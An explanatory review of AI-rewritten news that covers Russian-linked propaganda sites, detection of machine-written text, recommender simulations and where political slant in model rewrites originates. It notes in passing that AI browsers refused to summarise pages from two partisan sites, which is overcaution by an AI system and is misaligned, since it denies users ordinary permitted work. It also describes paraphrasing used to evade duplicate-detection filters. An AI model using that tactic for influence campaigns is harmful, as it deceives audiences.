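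The experiment may also have underestimated the effect of repetition. It took place in mid-2024, about four years after the campaigns began, and participants mostly disbelieved the claims already. They saw all the posts for a campaign in one sitting and judged only repeated claims, whereas experiments on repetition usually mix repeated claims with new ones.

When asked what they remembered, some participants just wrote that the posts were copied and pasted. Participants thought the paraphrased posts were meant to persuade them about as strongly as the identical ones, rating them 5.20 and 5.14 on a scale that probably went up to 6, even though paraphrasing should make copying harder to notice. Seven in ten posts made the same point, so perhaps no wording could have hidden the intent to persuade.

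Paraphrasing is more certain to help a campaign evade software that detects copied text. Platforms can find copied posts by looking for near-identical text, and X has said that it would suppress low-quality duplicates. A filter that matches words will miss many paraphrases, which helps a campaign stay online even if the paraphrases convince nobody new. DCWeekly's rewrites similarly kept a simple search from revealing the sources of its articles.

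### Who sees the articles

In May 2024 the operators of CopyCop registered 120 new websites in three days. They rewrote stories from American, British and Russian outlets within 24 hours of publication and ran them under more than 1,000 invented bylines. By early June the AI-generated articles had received "little to no amplification" on social media, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The sites were less than a month old, so the finding is weak evidence of their long-term prospects.

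Some of the invented stories spread much further than the rewritten articles. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the one about Zelensky's yachts, as did members of Congress, and posts from a sample of the later Armenian campaigns drew about 150 million views. This doesn't mean the rewriting was wasted, since the ordinary articles were only a backdrop for the invented ones.

It is hard to establish how much the rewritten news around it helped the yacht story. A story about a president's secret yachts might have spread from any website, or without one. French investigators found that Storm-1516 started more stories from throwaway social media accounts than from CopyCop's sites, so the operators evidently don't think a website full of other articles is essential.

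### Machine-written text among false claims

If machine-written disinformation is widespread, some of it should appear among the claims that fact-checkers examine. In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for it in MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts matched to fact-checked claims. They combined two detectors of machine-written text and counted only the most confident results. The detectors flagged 0.93 per cent of posts from 2021 and 1.85 per cent from 2023.

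These percentages are so low that the detectors' mistakes matter a great deal. Suppose that a share p of the posts is machine-written, that the detectors catch a share t of those, and that they wrongly flag a share f of the human posts. Then:

flagged share = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Macko and colleagues tested the detectors on collections of texts whose authorship was known. False alarm rates ranged from 0.25 to 5.8 per cent. On a collection of social media posts, which is probably the closest match to MultiClaim, t was about 0.50 and f about 0.011. With those values, the detectors would flag 1.1 per cent of a collection that contained no machine-written text, which is a larger share than they flagged in 2021.

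The increase is more informative than either level because a constant rate of false alarms mostly cancels out. Dividing the rise of 0.92 percentage points in flagged posts by 0.50 − 0.011 gives a real rise of about 1.9 points. If the error rates stayed the same, the machine-written share of posts may therefore have grown by about one post in fifty between 2021 and 2023.

Macko and colleagues are "highly confident" that at least 1.7 per cent of the texts from 2023 were machine-written. They base this on the detectors' worst precision in the tests, where 93 per cent of flagged texts were machine-written. But machine-written texts made up about half or more of every test collection. When such texts are rare, false alarms make up a much larger part of the flagged texts, so the 93 per cent figure doesn't apply.

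Machine-written text in a collection of false claims does not prove that anyone used a model to deceive. A person may have used one to translate or tidy up something they sincerely believed. In a separate collection of news articles about American elections, the detectors flagged 3.27 per cent of the fake articles and 2.61 per cent of the real ones. MultiClaim itself has only 786 posts rated true, and the detectors flagged about six of them, too few for a useful comparison.

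### A third of new websites

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that by mid-2025, about 35 per cent of newly published websites contained text that a detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted. They sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive had saved between August 2022 and May 2025. Reports that AI produces a third of new websites without a rise in false statements are based on this study.

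A more recent figure is lower because it also counts old pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from regular scans of the public web and corrected for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

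Rewritten news is only part of this, and neither study measures it separately. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of newspapers alone, in which Russell and colleagues examined 186,000 American articles from summer 2025. About 9 per cent showed signs of AI use, mostly at small local outlets.

To test whether false statements had become more common, Dolezal and colleagues had a model extract up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty people recruited online then looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, disputed or impossible to settle. The researchers compared the share of refuted claims in each month's pages with the amount of AI text that month. The correlation was −0.19 (p = 0.27), so months with more AI text had, if anything, a slightly smaller share of refuted claims.

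This is only partly reassuring, because a modest increase in false statements could easily have gone unnoticed. Each checker assessed claims from five articles, so there were at most 250 articles for the whole period, or fewer than eight a month. With so few months to compare, a correlation has to reach about a third in either direction to be statistically significant.

The measure is also poorly suited to the question about disinformation. A propaganda site that fills its pages with rewritten news will contain mostly true statements, and thousands of such pages would lower the average error rate. The occasional invented story may be an exclusive that no outsider can check, so it would count as unsettled. DCWeekly could have looked fairly accurate by this measure.

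Dolezal and colleagues found two significant changes as AI text spread, with web pages becoming more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. CopyCop's French rewrites, however, were more negative in tone than ordinary news, so the general trend on the web is a poor guide to what propagandists do with the same tools.

### Pages that few others link to

Visokay and colleagues also compared how often AI text appeared across six tiers of websites, sorted by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites that many other well-linked sites link to. In August 2026, 11.6 per cent of pages in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, contained AI text. In the bottom tier, which includes small businesses, clubs and personal sites, 27.5 per cent did.

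The two least-linked tiers account for 79 per cent of the growth since December 2021, not far above their share of all pages, which is about 70 per cent. The difference between 11.6 and 27.5 per cent is more informative.

PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each site. Over the whole study period, the bottom tier held 38 per cent of the pages but would receive 21 per cent of that person's time, while the top tier held 4 per cent of the pages and would receive 30 per cent. A count of AI pages therefore probably overstates how often people encounter AI text. But readers also arrive through searches, social media and recommendations, and a new propaganda site with few links can get a large audience from one popular post.

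### Could recommendation systems help?

News apps rank articles partly by their similarity to what a user has read before. In a simulation, Hu and colleagues tested whether such systems would favour rewritten fake news. They used the celebrity stories described earlier and records of which stories 5,000 Twitter users had shared or commented on. They trained two recommendation programs, LSTUR and NRMS, on these records and had them rank stories for each user.

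With only human-written stories, real news did better. Its lead is the percentage by which the share of top-five places held by real news exceeds the share held by fake news:

lead = (real share − fake share) ÷ fake share × 100

Hu and colleagues then added model-written versions of both the real and the fake stories. They always paraphrased the real ones but tried three instructions on the fake ones. A negative number in the table means fake news did better than real news.

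| How the model wrote the added fake news | Llama 3.1, LSTUR | Llama 3.1, NRMS | GPT-4o mini, LSTUR | GPT-4o mini, NRMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added (human-written stories only) | 30.6 | 27.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| Paraphrased | 13.5 | 9.4 | 16.9 | 13.6 |
| Rewritten "to make it more convincing" | −0.8 | −0.6 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Written from a title and some sentences | 13.7 | 8.9 | 23.0 | 26.3 |

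Real news's ranking lead over fake news shrank in every case. It disappeared when Llama rewrote the fake stories to be more convincing, the instruction closest to what a propagandist would want. When Hu and colleagues also put model-written stories into the users' histories and the training data, the effect sometimes grew. Fake news written from a title and some sentences eventually outranked real news.

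Hu and colleagues suggest that familiarity is the cause. Each recommendation program uses a small language model to process stories, and machine-written text tends to be more predictable to such a model than human text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the loosest instruction produced the most predictable fake stories, yet those stories disadvantaged real news the least in the first test with GPT-4o mini.

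The simulation also gave fake news a much better chance than it would have on a real news app. Half of the stories in every list were fake. The programs ranked stories by their text and ignored the publisher's reputation. There was no moderation, and no real users chose between the new versions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on people's views is unknown. Their results are a reason for news apps to test their own rankings, but a poor guide to how much rewritten disinformation people see now.

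### Are the fears overblown?

According to Macko and colleagues, Simon and colleagues argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because the information ecosystem has natural limits. The most obvious limit is attention. There were already more false stories online than anyone could read, and making articles cheaper to produce doesn't create more readers, so new stories have to compete for the same limited time.

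DCWeekly's history fits this argument quite well. The site had plenty of partisan articles before it used a model, because it could copy them from The Gateway Pundit for free. Propaganda also has limits that better prose may not remove. Only 38.7 per cent of Goldstein and colleagues' respondents found the original human-written propaganda trustworthy, and GPT-3's articles did about as well or slightly better. Today's models write much better than GPT-3, so the old experiments may underestimate them, but people still have to open an article before its prose can persuade them.

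Lucas and colleagues replied in 2024 that this general picture misses risks in some "longtail" contexts. Small languages and neglected towns are plausible examples. A fake local site in a town without a newspaper may have little competition, whereas English-speaking readers have plenty of other news. Macko and colleagues found the highest shares of posts flagged as machine-written in Polish and French, at 4.7 and 4.2 per cent, but neither is a small language, and detectors make different mistakes in different languages. The reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence about readers in such places.

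The argument about attention also assumes that the articles are meant to be read. It is a convincing answer to the fear that thousands of slanted rewrites will directly change millions of minds. It is weaker when the rewrites serve as cover, because a backdrop of ordinary news can disguise a fake site even if very few people read it. For now, propagandists can most plausibly expect rewriting to give them volume and cover. Comparing planted stories that start on well-stocked fake sites with similar ones that start on throwaway accounts would show how much the cover helps.

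## How does bias in a news corpus reach a rewritten story?

DCWeekly's operators asked for slanted rewrites, but an editor who asks only for fresh wording can get one too. The usual explanation is *bias inheritance*, in which a model reproduces a bias in its training corpus. Experiments show that this can happen, but it is less clear whether it explains most of the slant in a model like ChatGPT, because companies train such models in several stages and the later stages can change a model's political bias considerably.

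### What a biased corpus contains

A corpus can be biased even if each article in it is fair, because the selection of articles can be biased. In *Qbias*, Haak and Schaer (2023) sort news bias by where it occurs. Publishers choose which topics to cover and which views on a topic to include. Within an article, journalists can insert their own opinions, leave out necessary information or add unnecessary details. They can also choose subjective words, or words that cast doubt on a speaker, as "claims" does with Millbrook's finance office.

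The mix of outlets matters too. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the training data of several open models. In one corpus, RefinedWeb, politically slanted articles from left-leaning American news outlets made up 1.34 per cent of all documents, against 0.22 per cent from right-leaning outlets, a ratio of about six to one. But the study's list of popular outlets had 74 on the left and 20 on the right, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would still have leaned left by nearly four to one.

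Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also covered different topics. The left-leaning ones dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones more with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. A model may therefore learn to write about gun laws mainly from right-leaning documents, even if the corpus is balanced overall.

In some languages, a government controls much of the available news. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, a large multilingual corpus, for text that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents. These made up only 1.64 per cent of the total, but the share was as high as 24 per cent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

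A model also learns from its corpus whom to quote. If reports of council votes nearly always quote the finance office and rarely quote residents, the model is likely to treat the finance office as the default source.

Finally, some words recur beside one group or in one side's articles. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Viable Threat on News Reading*, measured this with a simple ratio:

ratio for a word = occurrences in one side's articles ÷ occurrences in the other side's articles

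A ratio near 1 means that a word is about equally common on both sides. "Suspicion" scored 1.0, despite its negative tone. The most lopsided entries were names, such as The Atlantic, which was 73 times as common on one side as on the other. The magazine's name may recur in its own articles, so these ratios can reflect wording particular to an outlet as well as its politics.

### Four places slant can come from

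Suppose a rewrite of the Millbrook story says the council "brushed aside" the residents. The phrase may come from the source article, the training corpus, the instruction tuning or the request. To find out which, an experimenter has to change one of these and hold the other three constant.

| Possible origin | What to change | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Source article | Use another outlet's report of the same vote | The slant of the rewrites follows the outlet |
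| Training corpus | Train copies of one model on different news | The copies slant the same article differently |
| Instruction tuning | Compare a base model with its tuned version | The slant appears or changes after tuning |
| Request | Ask for a neutral, left-wing or right-wing version | The slant follows the wording of the request |

Anyone with a chatbot can vary the source article or the request, but varying the training requires access to the model itself, which most commercial companies don't give. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a company's home region affects its training data, the languages its model supports and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

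Even with full access, base models are awkward to test because they don't reliably follow requests. Researchers usually phrase the request as the opening of a document instead. The tuned model gets an ordinary instruction, so the comparison changes the prompt as well as the tuning.

Some evidence suggests that the source article influences a model's output more when the model is given more of it. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the openings of real political articles and asked it to continue them. After openings of 20 to 80 tokens, the continuations more often resembled left-leaning coverage of the event. After 320 tokens, they shifted towards right-leaning coverage. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because right-leaning articles were shorter, so 320 tokens revealed about 40 per cent of an average one, compared with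 under 30 per cent of a left-leaning one. A model rewriting an article is given the full text rather than just an opening, so its own tendencies may affect the result less.

### Training a model to lean

The most direct way to test a corpus's effect is to train two copies of a model on opposite kinds of news. Gupta and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI. They used an automatic classifier to score 139,668 articles from 15 American news sources on a scale from −42 (left) to +42 (right). They then *fine-tuned* (trained further on a smaller, chosen set of texts) one copy on 85,664 left-leaning articles and the other on 44,004 right-leaning ones.

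The researchers then gave the models the openings of real articles. The left-trained model's version of a story about a video by Hillary Clinton's campaign added that Donald Trump's campaign "just couldn't do anything better", and the classifier scored it −13. The right-trained model's version of a story about farm labour scored only +5, and it changed the location of a meeting from the White House to San Jose. The models changed facts as well as tone, so these versions are poor examples of slanted but accurate rewriting.

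Twenty-four readers also judged the bias of the machine-written articles, including some from a second model called GROVER. They noticed a bias 92 per cent of the time but gave the correct rating only 63 per cent of the time. These results are weaker than the paper's claim that readers could easily identify the bias. The automatic scores have a problem too, because the same classifier sorted the training articles and scored the results. If it detected a publisher's habits rather than political bias, a model that copied those habits would still get the expected score.

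Haak and Schaer collected 21,747 articles that the media-rating site AllSides had labelled left, right or centre, and used them to fine-tune pairs of DistilBERT models, which are small models that fill in missing words. They trained some pairs on headlines, some on article text and some on both. To complete the sentence "Donald Trump is a", a model trained on right-labelled data predicted "hero" and one trained on left-labelled data predicted "fraud".

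The pairs trained only on headlines differed most from each other. Haak and Schaer think quotations made the models trained on full articles more alike, since journalists often quote people they disagree with. A left-leaning paper that quotes a Republican at length gives the model a lot of Republican language to learn from. If this is right, an outlet's political label is only a rough guide to what a model learns from it. However, a program that fills in one word at a time can't show how a whole story would change.

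Waight and colleagues tested a larger model, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They trained it further on Chinese state-coordinated media and then asked it about Chinese leaders and institutions. After further training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons when asked in Chinese. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese.

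This is strong evidence that news in a corpus can change a model's political slant, and 6,400 documents is a tiny amount by the field's standards. But the researchers added those documents all together at the end of training, and the same documents might have had less effect if scattered among billions of others. The test also used questions, and a model may well answer a question about a government more favorably without changing how it rewrites a report it is given.

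### The base models that hardly leaned

If the slant comes from the corpus, a base model should show it before tuning. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, found little sign of this. They chose 2,100 human-written articles, 300 each on politics, business, sport, religion, ecology, guns and LGBT issues. Nine models each wrote three versions of every article from the journalist's summary, as ordinary, left-wing and right-wing news, which produced 56,700 articles.

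Classifiers estimated the probability that each article was right-wing or left-wing. Trhlik and Stenetorp subtracted one from the other and compared the result with the score of the original:

alignment = P(right) − P(left)

shift = alignment of the generated article − alignment of the human article

If an original article scores +0.10 and its rewrite scores −0.25, the shift is −0.35, which is a move to the left. Comparing each rewrite with its original cancels some, but not necessarily all, of the classifier's bias.

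The instruction-tuned models mostly shifted the articles left, even when the request didn't mention politics. GPT-4 shifted them furthest, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat. Left-wing requests moved the articles clearly left, while right-wing requests mostly brought them only to the centre. The base models' articles stayed closer to the centre throughout, leaning slightly left, and didn't change consistently with the requested politics.

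A base model and its tuned version share the same original corpus, so the corpus alone can't explain a difference between them. This is the main reason to doubt that slant passes directly from old news to new. But although the study covered nine models, only Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 could be compared in both versions, and tuned Gemma stayed near the centre whatever the request. The study had no base version of GPT-4, the most slanted model.

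The models also saw only summaries, not the full articles. If a right-leaning article has a neutral summary and a model writes a neutral article from it, the result will be measured as a shift to the left, even though the model added no left-wing slant. The results might be quite different if the models rewrote the full articles, because they would then see the original wording.

### Separating the corpus from the tuning

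More recent studies disagree about which stage matters most. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and tuned versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese companies. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles so that favouring the defender wouldn't look like bias towards a country.

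The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China. The tuned version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. An instruction to be neutral weakened the preference but didn't remove it. In six of the seven pairs, tuning moved the model in the direction you would expect from its maker's home country or region, but seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. Of the four Chinese companies' models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

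The title is stronger than the experiment can support. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a preference that multiple-choice questions don't bring out, in which case tuning would reveal the bias rather than create it. They also can't tell whether any company wanted this result or whether it was a side effect of training the model to be helpful and harmless.

Ceron and colleagues found the political pattern before tuning, in most of the base models they tested. They measured each model's position on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, and compared it with the balance of opinion in its training texts. The average correlation was 0.88. For Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish its data at several stages, the correlation was about 0.91 before tuning and rose only to 0.96 after the first tuning stage.

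The three models' training corpora correlated almost perfectly with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen nearly as well as its own. The comparison also covered only eight issues. The match between models and their corpora is consistent with models inheriting political positions from the corpora, but it can't show that changing a corpus would change the model.

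The same study suggests why tuned models might lean more. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the original corpora, but by 6.3 to one in the first stage of Olmo 3's tuning data and 4.5 to one in the second. Only about 2.5 per cent of the tuning documents had a political lean, but a model learns how to answer people from the tuning data. That data is also a corpus, though a smaller one, so evidence that slant comes from tuning doesn't rule out training texts as the source.

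Other kinds of bias seem to depend more on the original training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data of different models and found that their cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement like those found in people) mostly stayed with the base model. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed Olmo 3 through its training. The biases it classes as deep were mostly in place before tuning, while the shallow ones kept growing. The overall proportion of bias rose from 35.8 per cent after the first tuning stage to 51.5 per cent after the last.

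The way researchers test for bias can also affect what they find. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that tuned models often show less bias when a question names a group openly, but may still show it when the group is only implied. A newsroom that tests its model only with direct questions about race or gender could therefore find little bias and still publish slanted rewrites.

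None of these experiments gave base and tuned models the same complete articles to rewrite. Researchers could do this with Olmo 3 by showing every version a few examples of rewriting, so that even the base model could do the task, and then comparing the slant at each training stage. For now, the most plausible account is that the original corpus supplies the associations and tuning strongly affects which of them appear in the text.

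### Is the bias built in?

Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful bias is an inevitable result of how these models work. On this view, better tuning can hide or move the bias but can't remove its cause.

Developers judge a language model's basic training by how well the model predicts human text. In Resnik's argument, the model has to learn the patterns behind the text to predict it well, and these include people's prejudices as well as grammar and facts about the world. Resnik's example is the word "nurse". In America, nurses work in healthcare, they often wear blue on the job, and most would choose a dress for a formal party. Working in healthcare is part of what the word means. The blue clothes and the dresses are only typical at present, and using a dress to guess who at a party is a nurse would be unfair to the men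 and women there. Resnik argues that a model trained only to predict text has no basis for separating these cases, because it learns all three as patterns of words. In a news rewrite, such a model might call an unnamed nurse "she" when the source article gave no gender.

Later tuning can't fully repair this, in Resnik's view. The usual method collects people's judgements of a model's answers and trains the model towards the answers they prefer. It also penalises large departures from the original model, since otherwise the text can turn into gibberish that still scores well. In outline, training tries to maximise:

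preference score − β × distance from the original model

β sets the strength of the penalty. When it is high, the model keeps more of its old associations, including harmful ones, but when it is low, the model may lose useful knowledge along with them. Resnik compares the process to squeezing a balloon and cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but were prejudiced against speakers of African American English.

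The easiest step to dispute is the claim that models can't tell what a word means from what is usually true of the thing it names. Downes (2025), a Canadian commentator on educational technology, doubts this claim, and Resnik admits to having no proof. Text may also contain some of the information a model needs to make the distinction. People often write "male nurse" but rarely "non-medical nurse", and a model could learn from this that gender isn't part of the definition. Text also includes many complaints about stereotypes. But a model may not use such clues when it writes, and Resnik argues that asking it directly can't settle whether it does, because biases may persist even when the model gives a good answer.

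Another objection is that people are biased too. Resnik replies that societies have long experience of recognising and countering human prejudice, and that engineers can change a model's design. One suggestion is to build models that separate a word's stable meaning from its associations. In Maryland Today's *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says* (2025), Resnik called such a change unlikely, given the money already invested in current methods.

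For rewritten news, the argument's main weakness is that it doesn't give the size or direction of a bias. It makes it plausible that every model has some harmful bias, but an editor can't use it to predict whether a given model's rewrites will favour the council or the residents, or whether the effect will be visible in one story in ten or one in a thousand. The nearly neutral base models in Trhlik and Stenetorp's study don't refute the argument, because it covers harmful associations in general, and a model with no clear party preference may still associate nurses with women.

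Resnik accepts that the conclusion depends on current practice, in which developers train general-purpose models on huge and largely unselected collections of text. A news agency might avoid some of the problem by training a model only on a carefully chosen archive, but the model would probably still inherit any slant in that archive.

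## Does one rewrite strengthen, weaken or replace the slant?

A single rewrite can strengthen, weaken or replace an article's slant, and the same model can do all three to different articles. In recent tests of summaries, models weakened a slant more often than they added one. But most of these tests use other models to score the slant, and the scores are often unreliable.

### Measuring the change

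Let s be the slant of a text on a scale from −1 to 1. For the Millbrook library story, −1 could mean entirely on the residents' side, 1 entirely on the council's side, and 0 even-handed. If x is the source article and y the rewrite, the simplest rule connecting their slants is a straight line:

s(y) = a + k × s(x)

Here k is the share of the source's slant that survives, and a is the slant that the model gives to an even-handed article. A model with a = 0 and k = 1 would leave every slant unchanged. With invented values of a = 0.15 and k = 0.7, one model can produce very different results.

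| Slant of the source | Slant of the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | Weakened |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | Amplified |
| 0 | 0.15 | Introduced |
| −0.2 | 0.01 | Erased |
| −0.8 | −0.41 | Weakened |

*Bias amplification* in a single rewrite means that the rewrite leans the same way as its source, but further. In symbols, s(x) and s(y) have the same sign, and

amplification = |s(y)| − |s(x)| > 0

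Only the article that started at 0.2 meets this definition, with an amplification of 0.09. Yet the model treated all five articles in the same way. With these values, the rule is equivalent to

s(y) − 0.5 = 0.7 × (s(x) − 0.5)

so every rewrite is 30 per cent closer to 0.5 than its source was. That point is the model's own leaning, and for any k between 0 and 1 it equals a ÷ (1 − k). The pull towards 0.5 amplifies articles that mildly favour the council and weakens those that favour it strongly. Articles on the residents' side lose some of their slant, and the mildest change sides. A source at −0.1, for example, becomes a rewrite at 0.08.

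A study's result can therefore depend on which articles the researchers choose and which average they report. If two articles score −0.8 and 0.8 and their rewrites score −0.41 and 0.71, the average strength of the slant falls from 0.8 to 0.56, while the average position moves from 0 to 0.15. A researcher could correctly report from the first average that the model reduces bias, or from the second that it favours the council.

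If k is above 1, the model exaggerates slant in both directions. In real models, the relationship between the original's slant and the rewrite's slant may not be linear, and k may differ between the two sides.

### The pull of likely wording

Rewrites can also amplify a bias in the corpus, even if no single rewrite leans further than its source. Suppose that 60 per cent of the library closures in a corpus appear as budget measures and 40 per cent as losses to the community, and that a model has learned exactly these probabilities. What it writes then depends partly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely choices. If p₁ and p₂ are the learned probabilities and T is the temperature, the software chooses the first framing with probability

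p₁^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the share of budget stories is still 60 per cent. At 0.5, the software squares both probabilities before comparing them, which gives 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent. As the temperature approaches 0, the software always takes the most likely option, and all the stories become budget stories. A temperature of 2 lowers the share to 55 per cent.

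This is an illustration, not a measurement. It treats framing as a single choice, but a model writes one token at a time, and the source article changes the probabilities of each token. For example, if the source opens with the residents, a rewrite probably will too.

Comparing each rewrite with its source could easily miss this kind of amplification. A single story that presents a closure as a budget measure is no more slanted than thousands of others in the corpus, and the problem appears only when a chain of local papers presents nearly every closure that way. To measure it, researchers would need to rewrite the same articles at several temperatures and count how often each framing appears. Kennedy and colleagues had their open models always choose the most likely token, so we can't tell from their results how much temperature matters.

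### Summaries compared with their sources

Many browsers can now summarise the page a reader has open. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested this feature in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. GPT-5.2 then scored the articles and summaries on a five-point scale from very left to very right.

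On average, 28.3 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 per cent of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, while 94.7 per cent of neutral articles got a neutral one. For a typical browser, about 1,650 slanted articles got a less slanted summary and about 440 neutral articles got a slanted one. Summaries of the other slanted articles, roughly 70 per cent, kept the slant or made it more extreme. The main results don't separate these two outcomes, so they don't show how often a summary amplified the slant.

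The browsers also differed in which kinds of articles they toned down. The table shows the percentage of each kind that got a more neutral summary.

| Kind of article | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 34 | 30 | 21 |
| Right-leaning | 53 | 28 | 19 |
| Favourable to Democrats | 37 | 38 | 30 |
| Hostile to Democrats | 37 | 33 | 30 |
| Favourable to Republicans | 53 | 40 | 31 |
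| Hostile to Republicans | 24 | 24 | 20 |

Chrome and Comet treated left-leaning and right-leaning articles about equally, as the straight-line rule predicts when a is close to 0 and k is below 1. Edge weakened the slant of right-leaning articles much more often than that of left-leaning ones, as a model with a leftward pull would. All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them.

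That last difference may come from the articles rather than the models. After reading a sample, Xia and colleagues suggest that the outlets may express praise and criticism differently. If praise is mostly in the adjectives and criticism is mostly in the reported events, a summary that keeps the events will lose more of the praise.

The summaries were also calmer. Anger weakened in the summaries of 56.1 per cent of the articles that expressed it and appeared in only 2.3 per cent of the summaries of articles that didn't. The gap was much smaller for fear, which weakened in the summaries of 21.2 per cent of fearful articles and appeared in 11.7 per cent of the summaries of the others.

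The sample leaves out some of the most partisan writing. Xia and colleagues had planned to include the right-wing sites Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. The results therefore don't show what a summary of a very extreme article would look like.

Kennedy and colleagues also compared summaries with their sources, using 1,000 articles labelled left, centre or right. When they asked for a faithful summary, its label matched the article's only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Gemini 3 Pro, the only model used for scoring, labelled most of the mismatched summaries centrist. It also tended to label real articles centrist, so some of the drift to the centre may be due to the scoring.

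*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models changed the framing of roughly one summary in five. Framing here means only whether GPT-4o mini classified a text as positive, negative or neutral. In the news test, four older models summarised 1,000 interviews from CNN and the American public broadcaster NPR, and the classification changed in 21.9 to 26.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

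The direction of the changes makes these figures less alarming. With GPT-3.5, 13.1 per cent of the summaries moved from positive or negative to neutral, 11.5 per cent moved the other way, and only 0.2 per cent switched between positive and negative. Random scoring errors could produce much the same pattern even if the summaries were faithful. Sentiment is also a poor measure of slant, since an interview can be equally negative about both parties.

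Alessa and colleagues also found that 4.0 to 6.1 per cent of the news summaries were clearly closer in meaning to the first third of the interview than to the middle. Such a summary gives more weight to what the source put first. If the Millbrook article opened with the residents, their protest would be the part most likely to be kept.

### Headlines

A headline is a very short rewrite. For *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) had five models write headlines for articles by 14 news organisations and compared the results with the outlets' own. All the articles were about Donald Trump's false claim, in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets.

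The researchers converted each headline into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured where it fell on a line between left-leaning and right-leaning coverage. The models' headlines leaned significantly further in the original direction in 3.0 per cent of cases and switched sides in 0.2 per cent. This measurement comes closest to the strict definition of amplification, and the rate is low. It varied by model, from 0.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 5.8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

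One news story is too few to estimate a general rate, and with this one, slant may be hard to separate from accuracy. Left-leaning outlets may have been quicker to call the claim false. If so, adding "false" to a headline would move it left on the scale while making it more accurate.

The scale also misses changes that aren't about left and right. All five models mentioned the immigrants' ethnicity more often than the original headlines did. In 18.5 per cent of the models' headlines, nothing indicated that the claim was untrue. A headline that names Haitians and repeats the claim without correcting it could do harm even if its political score is the same as the original's.

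### Studies with a different baseline

Some of the best-known results don't compare the output with its source at all. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, all now old, wrote three summaries of each article, which were an ordinary one, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the ordinary summaries from the partisan ones and calculated

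P = accuracy at telling Democratic from ordinary − accuracy at telling Republican from ordinary

If a classifier picks out the Democratic summaries 60 per cent of the time and the Republican ones 69 per cent of the time, P is −9 percentage points, which means the ordinary summaries are closer to the Democratic ones. The largest gaps were −9.49 points for guns and −6.14 for healthcare.

Vijay and colleagues conclude that the default summaries have a liberal bias. However, the source articles may also have leaned liberal, in which case a faithful summary would get the same score. The result could also arise if the models exaggerated more when writing for Republicans, because exaggerated summaries are easier to pick out. The gaps show which partisan version an ordinary summary resembles, but not whether the model changed the story's slant.

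*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems, many of them several years old, with human-written summaries of the same articles. Three OpenAI models classified each summary by majority vote according to whether it imposed an interpretation on the event. In one case, the human summary reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The machine-generated summary began "South Africa has been hit by a growing scandal".

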